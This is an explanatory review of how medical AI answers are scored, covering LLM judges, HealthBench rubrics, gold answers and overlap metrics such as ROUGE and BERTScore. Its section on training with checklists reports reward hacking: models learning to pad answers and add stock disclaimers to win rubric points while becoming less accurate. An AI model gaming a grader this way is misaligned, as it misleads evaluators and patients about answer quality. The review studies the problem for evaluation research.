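*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports something similar outside medicine. The researchers took lists of acceptable answers, removed a correct item or added a wrong one, and had models review them. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught the additions six to seven times as often as the omissions. For a model with 72 billion parameters the ratio fell to 2.3, but mainly because it suggested far more items overall, and it was not much better at finding what was really missing. On lists with nothing missing,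 unnecessary suggestions rose from about 1.1 to 5.5 per list with the larger model.

The method that helped most with omissions may also show how a judge could overlook surplus content. In Fox and colleagues' method, a model first listed the facts in the transcript, then the judge checked whether the note contained each one. With a Gemini judge, the score for omissions rose from 0.67 to about 0.80. The score for added or altered facts fell from 1.00 to 0.58, although that comparison used only 20 pairs. Checking a note against a list of expected facts doesn't require the judge to look at anything else. If judges grade medical answers against a similar implicit list, they would overlook surplus material too, but nobody has shown that they do.

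There is weaker support for the other half of the explanation, that judges miss irrelevance because they know too little about the asker. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judges on whether claims had support in a source document. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was 0.57 to 0.59 without the document, not far above guessing, and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than those in the Rwandan study, so greater ability didn't make up for missing information. By analogy, even a highly capable judge may be unable to recognise irrelevance if it lacks the facts about the asker.

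The analogy is imperfect, though, because missing information can evidently make a judge either more lenient or more suspicious. Without the source, the judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text of error-free answers as wrong.

The judges in the Rwandan study also had a fair amount of detail about each case. Rutunda and colleagues had trained the health workers to include the patient's symptoms, age and background, and nurses had rejected questions without enough detail to answer. The judges more plausibly lacked knowledge of local practice, such as which advice a health worker in a Rwandan village can use. Williams and colleagues suggest that adding national guidelines and other local context to the prompt might bring the judges closer to the clinicians, but they didn't test this.

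A second explanation is that true but unnecessary content contains no error to catch. A judge that goes through an answer looking for mistakes will pass every sentence of the comprehensive pill answer. The clinical notes lend this some support, because they show that judges are good at detecting incorrect additions. They don't show how the same judges react to additions that are true but useless. A researcher could test this by adding either a false sentence or a true but irrelevant one to the same medical answer and comparing the deductions. Until someone does, this explanation is plausible but incomplete. It also can't fully explain the behaviour of judges in general, since the image judges described earlier often preferred the more informative answer even when it was wrong.

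AI judges may penalise irrelevant content lightly partly because it barely slows them down. A model processes ten sentences in seconds, while a health worker with a sick child in front of her has to find the one useful sentence among them. This is conjecture, and it can't explain why judges differ so much. Extra text burdens GPT-5 and MedGemma no more than it burdens Gemini, yet their preference for length was no stronger than the clinicians'. The clinicians weren't in the health worker's position either, as they were paid to grade answers and weren't treating the patient.

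The last possible explanation is preference training. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that the model learns to write the kind of answer people choose. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer answers are over-represented among those chosen, and that training can greatly amplify a slight skew. A model that has learned to write thorough answers might then favour them when it acts as a judge.

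Good evidence supports the first step of that argument, with two qualifications. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often do want more detail, so part of the skew may be legitimate. Such training also doesn't always produce a preference for length, and most of the reward models in *One Bias After Another* didn't show one.

The second step, from writing to judging, is conjecture. A direct test would have the same model grade the same medical answers, some containing true but irrelevant sentences, before and after preference training. Leniency that appeared only after training would be strong evidence for this cause. If the model was lenient from the start, the explanation would have to lie in how models evaluate text more generally, and retraining them on better preferences might do little to remove the leniency.

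## How checklist grading turns breadth into points

If a checklist includes items that the person asking doesn't need, a comprehensive answer can score higher even when the judge isn't biased towards breadth.

### How HealthBench calculates a score

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, and developers of medical models now routinely report their scores on it. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations with members of the public or health professionals, each ending in a message that the tested model must answer. Each conversation has its own rubric. According to *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a technical report on a medical model, 262 doctors wrote the rubrics' 48,562 criteria.

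Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote two examples: an answer gains 7 points if it states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The judge is normally GPT-4.1, and the formula for the score is:

> score = (positive points earned − penalty points incurred) / sum of all positive points

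An answer that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty scores 1. A single answer can score below 0, but HealthBench clips averages to the range 0 to 1.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example in which a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose joint won't stop bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. Under the criteria they list, an answer earns 10 points for saying in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The tested system mentioned fluids but gave no dose of clotting factor and didn't say to call for help. Its total on these four criteria is −3 out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12.

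The judge seems to apply the criteria about as reliably as doctors do. Agnoli and colleagues compared its grades with doctors' grades on 3,000 examples, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and reaches 1 when two graders always agree. The judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.707 against the doctors, who scored 0.681 against each other. This comparison doesn't measure whether the criteria suit the person asking.

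### Grading the missed-pill answers

Suppose a clinician writes the following rubric for the missed-pill question. The first three criteria are the gold points, the next four cover the additional topics in the comprehensive answer, and the last is a penalty.

| Invented criterion | Points | Focused answer | Comprehensive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the missed pill now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
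| Says that no extra contraception is necessary | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Says to carry on with the pack | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains what to do after missing two or more pills | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Says when to consider emergency contraception | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains what to do about vomiting or diarrhoea | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mentions sexually transmitted infections | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Buries the answer under other information | −4 | 0 | −4 |
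| Total | 34 available | 22 | 30 |
| Score | | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The comprehensive answer comfortably outscores the focused one, even though the rubric looks sensible and the judge makes no mistakes. The core criteria carry nearly twice as many points as the general ones, and the rubric penalises burying the answer.

The reason is that both answers earn all the core points, so those points don't affect which one wins. If C is the total for the core criteria, G the total for the general ones and P the penalty, the scores are:

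> focused = C / (C + G)
>
> comprehensive = (C + G − P) / (C + G)
>
> difference = (G − P) / (C + G)

With these weights, the difference is 8/34, or 0.24. The comprehensive answer scores higher whenever the general criteria are worth more than the penalty, regardless of how much the core criteria are worth. Raising all three core criteria to 10 points, the most HealthBench allows, would narrow the gap, but the comprehensive answer would still score higher, with 38/42 (0.90) against 30/42 (0.71) for the focused one.

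The clinician would have to deduct more than 12 points to reverse the order with the penalty alone, but a single HealthBench criterion can deduct at most 10. That would still leave the comprehensive answer ahead, at 24/34, or 0.71, against 0.65, so the clinician would need a second penalty. The clinician could instead make the general criteria worth less than 4 points in total. If each is worth one point, the answers tie. If the clinician also drops the criterion on infections, the focused answer wins by 0.88 to 0.84.

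All of this assumes that the judge applies the penalty. The comprehensive answer opens with the correct advice, so a judge could reasonably decide that it buries nothing and give it full marks. Most of the judges in the Rwandan study were too lenient on irrelevant content, so judges may often fail to apply a penalty of this kind.

### Why most criteria ask for content

Presence criteria, which give an answer credit for containing something, dominate real rubrics too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. They came from 500 rubrics in RubricHub, a large collection that software generated from reference answers. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Nearly half the weight was on specific assertions, such as a particular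 fact about blood volume in pregnancy. HealthBench's doctors wrote somewhat more balanced rubrics, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because a rubric can list the facts, warnings and formatting a good answer should have, but can't list every way an answer might be bloated, tangential or subtly wrong. For the missed pill question, a clinician can write down the seven useful topics in a few minutes. To penalise digressions, the clinician would have to foresee each one, such as antibiotics, blood clots, how the pill prevents ovulation or the merits of an implant. A catch-all criterion such as "is overly verbose" covers them all, but leaves the judge to decide how much is too much.

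Even the criteria that carry penalties may not discourage unnecessary material. About 30% of the HealthBench criteria in Agnoli and colleagues' sample have negative points, but some of these penalise omissions. In the haemophilia example, avoiding the 10-point penalty requires adding something. Other criteria penalise false statements, and the comprehensive pill answer contains none by the CDC's standards. Nobody appears to have counted how many HealthBench criteria penalise content that is true but unnecessary.

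Negative criteria are also harder for a judge to apply. Baichuan-M2's developers found that when they asked a judge whether an answer conformed to a negative criterion, it often assessed whether the answer was good or bad instead of whether the unwanted behaviour was present. They therefore wrote a separate prompt for negative criteria.

### Training a model on checklists

A small advantage for breadth matters more when developers use rubric scores to train models. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge marks each against the question's rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model may then learn to raise its score without getting better at what the score should measure, a problem called reward hacking.

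Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub. Their better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria, so marking errors were fairly rare. They then compared the model's answers before and after training, on questions like those in the training set and on HealthBench. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

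| | RubricHub, before | RubricHub, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence criteria satisfied | 27.6% | 42.5% | 40.6% | 49.3% |
| Absence criteria satisfied | 51.6% | 49.6% | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Average length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 | 2,067 | 3,444 |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
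| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the RubricHub questions, the trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and satisfied many more presence criteria but slightly fewer absence criteria. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where satisfaction rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add that advice to almost any medical answer without understanding the case.

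The number of incorrect claims also rose. Mahmoud and colleagues compared successive versions of the answer to the same question as training went on. Versions that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met. The simplest explanation is that longer answers have more room for errors, not that meeting the criteria made each claim less reliable. Meeting more absence criteria was not correlated with length.

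The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it compared answers using the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubrics. There is much evidence that judges left to their own standards favour comprehensive answers, but the prompt for the comparison without rubrics asked for separate scores for conciseness and relevance, and told the judges that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. The longer answers also contained more errors. The reversal therefore shows that a checklist can favour breadth more than a well-instructed judge does, but not that judges without a checklist generally avoid the problem.

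The changes on HealthBench were in the same direction but smaller, and safety ratings barely moved. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this fits with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. The rubrics can't be the whole explanation, because the model never trained on them, so their balance can't have affected the length of its answers. The questions probably called for less expansion.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this analysis correlational. Gains on presence criteria, longer answers and more incorrect claims occurred together, but the analysis doesn't show that the imbalance in the rubrics caused them. A direct test would reweight the two kinds of criteria and retrain the model, which they leave for future work. They also trained each version of the model only once.

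*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a causal test because the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the rubric score changed. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice, name one extra item and still score higher. Recommending an unwarranted, high-risk test raised the score by 0.3. A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the score by about one point, so neither the lost recommendation nor the needless test made a clear difference.

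These edits show a weakness in how the rubrics weight their items as well as in how they add up the points. In the haemophilia example, HealthBench's doctors made the call for help worth a difference of 20 points, which would be hard to make up elsewhere in the answer. The medical rubrics in the editing experiment came from RubricHub, which evidently gave the key recommendation much less weight.

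The same researchers also trained a small model on these rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that reflect a consensus among doctors, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't restore the lost score, but changing how the criteria are combined recovered part of it.

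A lenient judge makes matters worse, because a broad answer contains more material that it might accept as close enough. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 65% of the medical criteria it newly credited towards the end of training were ones that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Across their medical and science runs, the most common error was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion, and in about a fifth of cases the answer was only on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar problem, "vacuous credit", in which a judge awards points even though the required information or action is missing.

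### Whether length itself earns points

These results could mean that rubric judges simply reward long answers. The best evidence for a link with length comes from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Zhao and colleagues asked two models to answer each of 406 clinical questions concisely, normally and in detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by an average of 0.058 for every 1,000 additional Chinese characters, which hold considerably more than 1,000 characters of English. Differences between questions can't explain the rise, because every question was answered in all three ways. But asking a model for detail adds content as well as words, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their figure combines the two.

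Short answers lose points mainly for what they leave out. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results, which averaged 283 words. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content. *MDIA* (2026), a report on a diagnostic system, found a similar pattern on HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark that also deducts points for length. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged a rubric score of 0.47, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 characters averaged 0.71.

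It is less clear how much of the missing content mattered. On the consensus criteria alone, the overviews earned 84.2% of the points. They may have covered what most doctors consider essential and missed details that only the rubric's author had asked for. But consensus criteria also tend to be more general, such as containing no factual errors, and may just be easier to meet. The overviews also made harmful or false claims. Where a rubric named a specific inaccurate or dangerous claim to avoid, 22.2% of them contained one.

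Another study found almost no relationship between an answer's length and its score. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) trained small models in several ways and checked whether length could explain which method did best on HealthBench. The correlation was never larger than 0.08 in either direction, and adjusting for length didn't change the ranking of the methods.

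That is good evidence that length didn't decide their comparison, but weaker evidence about HealthBench in general. The methods' average lengths ranged only from 1,157 to 1,700 characters, and the correlation mixes different questions. If hard questions get long answers and low scores, the correlation can hide a tendency for longer answers to the same question to score higher. Mahmoud and colleagues had this problem with incorrect claims, whose relationship with rubric scores became visible only when they compared answers to the same question. The correlation of 0.14 that Agnoli and colleagues report for the overviews has the same limitation.

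Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, separated length from coverage more cleanly, though with school exams instead of medical questions. Two families of models answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, and six judges graded the answers against the official marking guidance. For a given question, longer answers tended to score higher, with typical correlations between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge. This does not seem to reflect a strong preference for length itself, because one family wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's but had nearly the same average score (0.875 versus 0.868). At the highest effort setting, the terser family scored 0.055 higher.

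Lin argues that an answer to a given question is often longer because it covers more of the criteria, so length correlates with coverage. Extra length that is only a matter of style doesn't raise the score. The study shows that length and score can correlate strongly without a preference for length. It doesn't rule out such a preference in much longer medical answers, because it has few questions and no human graders, and even the longer answers averaged only about 520 Chinese characters.

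Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed HealthBench criteria into 29 reusable ones and trained models on those that suited each question. The trained model's answers averaged 364 tokens (words or pieces of words), down from 683 before training. Training on HealthBench's original criteria also shortened answers, to 425 tokens.

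One of the 29 criteria penalises long or redundant answers, and the model could see the selected criteria while it wrote, so that criterion could work as an instruction to be brief. The type of task probably mattered too. Yang and colleagues trained the model on health data tasks, such as turning a few details about a child's ear infection into a clinical note. The untrained model added examination findings nobody had reported and scored −0.25, while the trained model kept to the facts it had and scored 0.82. Extra content in a note like this is often invented, which several of the criteria penalise. Yang and colleagues also warn that shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts, such as stock phrases that satisfy a criterion without improving the answer.

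The evidence suggests that a checklist rewards length only when the extra words meet more criteria. If so, padding the focused pill answer would leave it at 22 points, while a terse version of the comprehensive one would keep all its positive points and might avoid the penalty for burying the answer.

The contents of the checklist therefore matter more than the length of the answer. Exam boards mostly give marks for what the question asks, so a student gains little by adding related topics. If the clinician's rubric contained only the three core criteria for the missed pill, both answers would score 1.00. Adding the penalty for burying the answer would lower the comprehensive answer's score to 18/22, or 0.82.

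## Why scores based on a gold answer disagree with judges

A checklist can give points to the comprehensive answer for every additional topic, but the most common scores based on a gold answer fall when an answer contains words that the gold answer lacks. These scores and a judge can therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders, and neither ranking is necessarily right.

### Counting shared words

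The simplest gold-answer-based metrics count the words that two texts have in common:

> precision = shared words / words in the answer
>
> recall = shared words / words in the gold answer
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when an answer adds material that isn't in the gold answer, and recall falls when it leaves out material that is. F1 combines them and stays close to the lower of the two.

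Suppose the gold answer for the missed pill has 30 words. The counts below are invented, and the answers are longer than the two quoted at the start.

| | Focused answer | Comprehensive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 40 | 240 |
| Words shared with the gold answer | 22 | 27 |
| Precision | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Recall | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The comprehensive answer has higher recall than the focused one but a much lower F1. If a researcher reports an overlap score without naming the version, the score could support either ranking.

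F1 penalises long answers whatever their extra words say. It can also be written as twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts, so even if the comprehensive answer contained all 30 gold words, it would score only 60/270, or 0.22. A 40-word answer would beat that by sharing eight words with the gold answer, and four of those could be "you", "take", "the" and "pill". Even an answer that told the person to skip the missed pill might well score higher than the comprehensive one. F1 also deducts as much for a warning the person needs as for an equally long passage on sexually transmitted infections.

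ROUGE, a family of metrics from research on summaries, applies this arithmetic to different units. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, a study of doctors' letters, gives the example of the reference "I love machine learning" and the output "I like machine learning very much". Three of the four reference words match, which gives a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.75, but only one of the three reference pairs does, which gives a ROUGE-2 recall of 0.33.

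Two related metrics come from machine translation. BLEU measures precision and penalises very short outputs. METEOR weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. Without its adjustments for synonyms and word order, METEOR would narrow the gap in the example, but the focused answer would still score higher, at 0.71 against 0.53.

### Matching meanings with BERTScore

Word counts give almost no credit for a paraphrase. "No backup method needed" shares only the word "no" with "no extra contraception necessary".

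BERTScore is meant to solve this by using a small language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. It pairs each word of the answer with the most similar word in the gold answer and averages the similarities to get precision. Pairing in the other direction gives recall, and F1 combines the two as before.

BERTScore values tend to cluster because even unrelated words have fairly similar vectors. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a test on Greek school exams, BERTScore gave 0.70 to a completely wrong maths answer that a judge scored 0. The models' average BERTScores ranged only from 0.64 to 0.71. This clustering should also reduce the penalty for surplus material, since each unnecessary word is still matched with a moderately similar one.

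Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation*, point out that ROUGE and BERTScore are insensitive to negation. "You need extra contraception" would score nearly as well as "you don't need extra contraception".

The metrics do carry some information about surplus content, though. Hijazi and colleagues used experts' ratings from BioASQ, a yearly challenge in answering biomedical questions. The experts had separately rated how much of each answer was in the gold answer (precision) and how much of the gold answer was in the answer (recall). ROUGE-2 F1, which is based on shared word pairs, had a correlation of 0.41 with the precision ratings but only 0.27 with the recall ratings. For a GPT-3.5 judge with a plain prompt, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.30. Counting word pairs was therefore at least as good as that judge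 at detecting surplus content, although fine-tuning the judge raised its correlation with the precision ratings to 0.54. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and all the answers came from one team's systems.

### What a judge does with a gold answer

Showing a judge the gold answer usually brings its scores closer to those of experts, but by very different amounts.

Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected 16,041 expert judgements for *MORQA*, covering answers to medical questions in English and Chinese. Many of the questions came with photographs of wounds or skin conditions. Medical professionals had written several gold answers to many of the questions, so the researchers could vary how many GPT-4o saw when it judged an answer. On the English wound questions, GPT-4o's correlation with the experts' overall ratings rose from 0.24 with no gold answer to 0.32 with one and 0.38 with three. On the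 skin questions, it rose from 0.18 with none to 0.42 with one, then fell to 0.38 with three, possibly because the gold answers to those questions differed so much from one another.

In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (2026), Zhao, Oh and colleagues asked seven models 25 questions about rare lymphatic diseases, and three specialists rated the accuracy of every answer. GPT-4's answers received the highest ratings, so the researchers used them as the gold answers and tested judges on the other six models' 150 answers. GPT-4's scores as a judge had a correlation of 0.76 with the specialists' ratings when it saw the gold answer, and 0.66 or 0.69 when it did not (the paper gives both figures). Seeing the gold answer raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.51 for a smaller judge, DeepSeek-R1-14B, but did not raise it for Qwen3-32B.

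When GPT-4 could see the gold answer, its scores had almost no correlation with length (0.03), less than the specialists' scores had (0.17). This is some evidence that a gold answer can limit a judge's preference for length. But GPT-4 was told to score only accuracy, which gives a judge less reason to reward breadth than scoring completeness would.

A gold answer can also make judges agree with each other more often. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which used general tasks, agreement between pairs of judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when the judges received a reference.

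However, judges can also rely on their own knowledge when comparing an answer with the gold answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the gold answers to general knowledge and science questions with wrong ones and told judges to grade against whatever gold answer they received. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges often rejected an answer that matched the gold answer they were given because it contradicted their own knowledge. GPT-5 followed the instruction much more consistently, and its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

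An AI judge that strictly follows the gold answer when grading medical answers will repeat its mistakes and gaps. If the judge relies on its own knowledge instead, it might accept a good answer that an outdated gold answer would count as wrong, but it might also overrule a correct local guideline, such as the British threshold for diarrhoea.

### When the two kinds of score rank models differently

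*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) scored the same 5,000 answers both ways. Five small models each answered 100 consumer health questions ten times, in at most six sentences. The judge, a small version of GPT-OSS, had access to the gold answer and scored correctness and safety from 0 to 1.

On the 50 questions from MedQuAD, whose gold answers come from US government health websites, Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly higher word-overlap F1 than GPT-4.1-nano (0.287 against 0.266) but a much lower judge score (0.565 against 0.733). BERTScore was 0.848 for both. Llama's lead in F1 may be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap considerably, but those for the judge scores don't. Buskila attributes the difference to GPT-4.1-nano's tendency to rephrase and restructure. That is plausible, and bloated answers are a less likely cause because answers were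 limited to six sentences.

One question was about the genes that cause hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a condition in which benign bone tumours form. The gold answer names EXT1 and EXT2, and so did GPT-4.1-nano. MedGemma 1.5 4B named the wrong gene, GNAS, yet it scored higher than GPT-4.1-nano on F1 (0.27 against 0.25) and ROUGE-L (0.16 against 0.15). The judge gave MedGemma 0.00 and GPT-4.1-nano 0.92. A gene's name is only a word or two among many stock phrases about inherited disease, so getting it wrong hardly affects the overlap with the gold answer's wording.

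Fine-tuning can raise overlap by teaching a model the style of the gold answers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metrics Disagree*, which appeared only in March 2026, trained Llama-2-7B on a collection of 5,000 patient–doctor exchanges that ChatGPT had written. On 84 exchanges, the trained model beat the original on all five overlap metrics, with ROUGE-1 F1 rising from 0.182 to 0.221 and BLEU from 0.003 to 0.022. GPT-4 then scored both models' answers to 20 queries and slightly favoured the original on all four criteria:

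| Criterion (out of 5) | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Helpfulness | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| Relevance | 2.75 | 2.60 |

Sun and colleagues overstate this in calling it a profound disagreement, because none of the differences in GPT-4's scores was statistically significant and 20 queries are too few to rule out a modest gain from the training. The overlap scores are also hard to interpret, because the gold answers came from the same collection as the training data. The fine-tuned model may have picked up ChatGPT's phrasing without giving better advice. No clinician rated the answers, so we cannot tell which score was closer to the truth.

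The rare-disease study contains a clearer reversal. Llama 3.2 scored well above Gemma 2 on ROUGE-L (0.22 against 0.14) but well below it with the GPT-4 judge (2.60 against 3.12 out of 5). The specialists saw practically no difference between the two, rating Llama 3.2 at 2.93 and Gemma 2 at 2.95.

Retrieval systems, which look up documents before they answer, might show similar splits, because a retrieved passage could bring in the gold answer's wording or add correct material that the gold answer lacks. The evidence comes from separate studies, though. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on seven sets of open-ended questions, and retrieval never raised a model's average ROUGE-L by more than 1.2 points out of 100. The main exception was BioASQ, where PubMed abstracts raised Llama 3.1 8B from 21.7 to 27.4. BioASQ's questions are based on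 the PubMed literature, so the gain may reflect shared wording as well as better content. On MedQuAD, the same abstracts lowered the larger Llama model from 18.4 to 15.7.

*MedBioRAG* (2025) reports that a system combining retrieval with fine-tuning got higher ROUGE and BLEU scores on consumer health questions. In *MRAG* (2026), GPT-4 judged long answers to be more useful, more knowledgeable and better reasoned when the system used retrieval. The two papers differ in their systems, questions and gold answers, so these results can't establish that any retrieval system gained on one kind of score and lost on the other.

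### When the gold answer is too narrow

Another of Buskila's questions was "Can alprazolam lower blood pressure?" The gold answer is a single finding that alprazolam, an anxiety drug, worked as well as a standard blood-pressure drug in emergency patients with very high readings. Gemma 3 4B answered yes and received 0.83 from the judge. GPT-4.1-nano cautioned that doctors don't typically use or recommend alprazolam for high blood pressure, and received 0.04.

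Some deduction may be fair, since the question was whether alprazolam lowers blood pressure and the caution is about whether doctors prescribe it for that purpose. But scoring the answer near zero treats a sensible warning as if it were false. A reader told only that the drug lowers blood pressure might draw a dangerous conclusion.

The same could happen with the missed pill. Suppose an answer adds "if you have missed other pills recently, you may need extra contraception". The gold answer says that no extra contraception is necessary, so a judge that compares the two sentences too literally could mistake this condition for a contradiction. Overlap metrics would also deduct for the added words, as they would for any addition.

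Researchers can make the judge rely less on the gold answer. The scoring guide in *HealMed* (2026) gives an answer full marks for completeness even if it omits details in the gold answer, as long as the question doesn't require them. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark on hospital records, the gold answer is only guidance, and the question determines which details are necessary. Such instructions should keep a focused answer from losing marks when the gold answer is too broad. They help less when the gold answer is too narrow, because the judge still has to decide whether a caution missing from it belongs in the response.

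Even a good gold answer is one clinician's version among several. Yim and colleagues took one doctor's gold answer to each wound question and scored it against the other two, as if a model had written it. In English, both automatic scores ranked GPT-4o's answers above these gold answers, although experts preferred the gold answers. The gold answers averaged 0.44 on ROUGE-L and 0.55 out of 1 with GPT-4o as the judge, while GPT-4o's answers averaged 0.45 and 0.61. The experts' scores were 0.98 for the gold answers and 0.86 for GPT-4o's. The comparison was not quite even, since GPT-4o's answers had three gold answers to match instead of two, and GPT-4o was judging its own answers.

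### When the verdict depends on who wrote the answer

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 100 open-ended questions from *MediQAl*, a French medical dataset. A physician decided whether each of the 500 answers was equivalent to the gold answer. Several judges then made the same decision, with the gold answer in view. Their instructions were to accept an answer if it covered the essential information, even if it added or omitted details.

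The table gives the number of answers accepted out of 100 for each model, worked out from the published agreement figures.

| Answers written by | Average characters | Physician | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen-80B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B, fine-tuned | 121 | 29 | 9 | 7 | 20 | 26 |
| Qwen 4B, fine-tuned | 296 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| Qwen 4B | 1,620 | 37 | 22 | 33 | 38 | 65 |
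| Gemma 3 4B | 1,853 | 35 | 10 | 26 | 29 | 48 |
| MedGemma 4B | 1,909 | 34 | 12 | 24 | 30 | 48 |

Belmadani and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 and Gemini tend to reject concise answers. The counts support this only for Gemini, which accepted 7 of the shortest answers when the physician accepted 29. GPT-5.1 was about as harsh on Gemma 3's long answers as on the fine-tuned Llama's short ones.

MedGemma-27B favours long answers most clearly, although the researchers describe it as one of the more consistent judges. It accepted 46 of the short answers from the two fine-tuned models, close to the physician's 44. It accepted 161 of the long answers, against the physician's 106, and the physician had rejected 76 of those 161. The prompt may have contributed, because a long answer contains more passages that a judge could count as the essential information, and the judges had no instruction to deduct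 for the rest.

The answering models differ in more than length, so the cause could be something else about their style. A second clinician checked only ten answers, so the labels depend mostly on one physician, who could be generous. For a question about which instruments a doctor can use for indirect laryngoscopy, an examination of the throat, the physician accepted an answer that implied the instruments without listing them. Some of GPT-5.1's many rejections may therefore come from a stricter reading of the gold answer.

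### Which score is closer to the experts

In most of these comparisons, the best judge agreed with experts more closely than the overlap metrics did, but the size of its advantage varies greatly. The figures below are correlations with expert ratings, and all the judges saw a gold answer.

| Questions | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, English (Yim and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
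| Consumer health, English (Yim and colleagues) | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Wounds, English (Yim and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Online consultations, Chinese (Yim and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Rare diseases (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| French medical questions (Belmadani and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The rows use different correlation formulas and rating scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. BERTScore did almost as well as the best judge on consumer health questions and better on the Chinese consultations, where Yim and colleagues suspect that short answers made matching easier. The judge's correlation for rare diseases may be high partly because GPT-4 was both the best judge and the writer of the gold answers.

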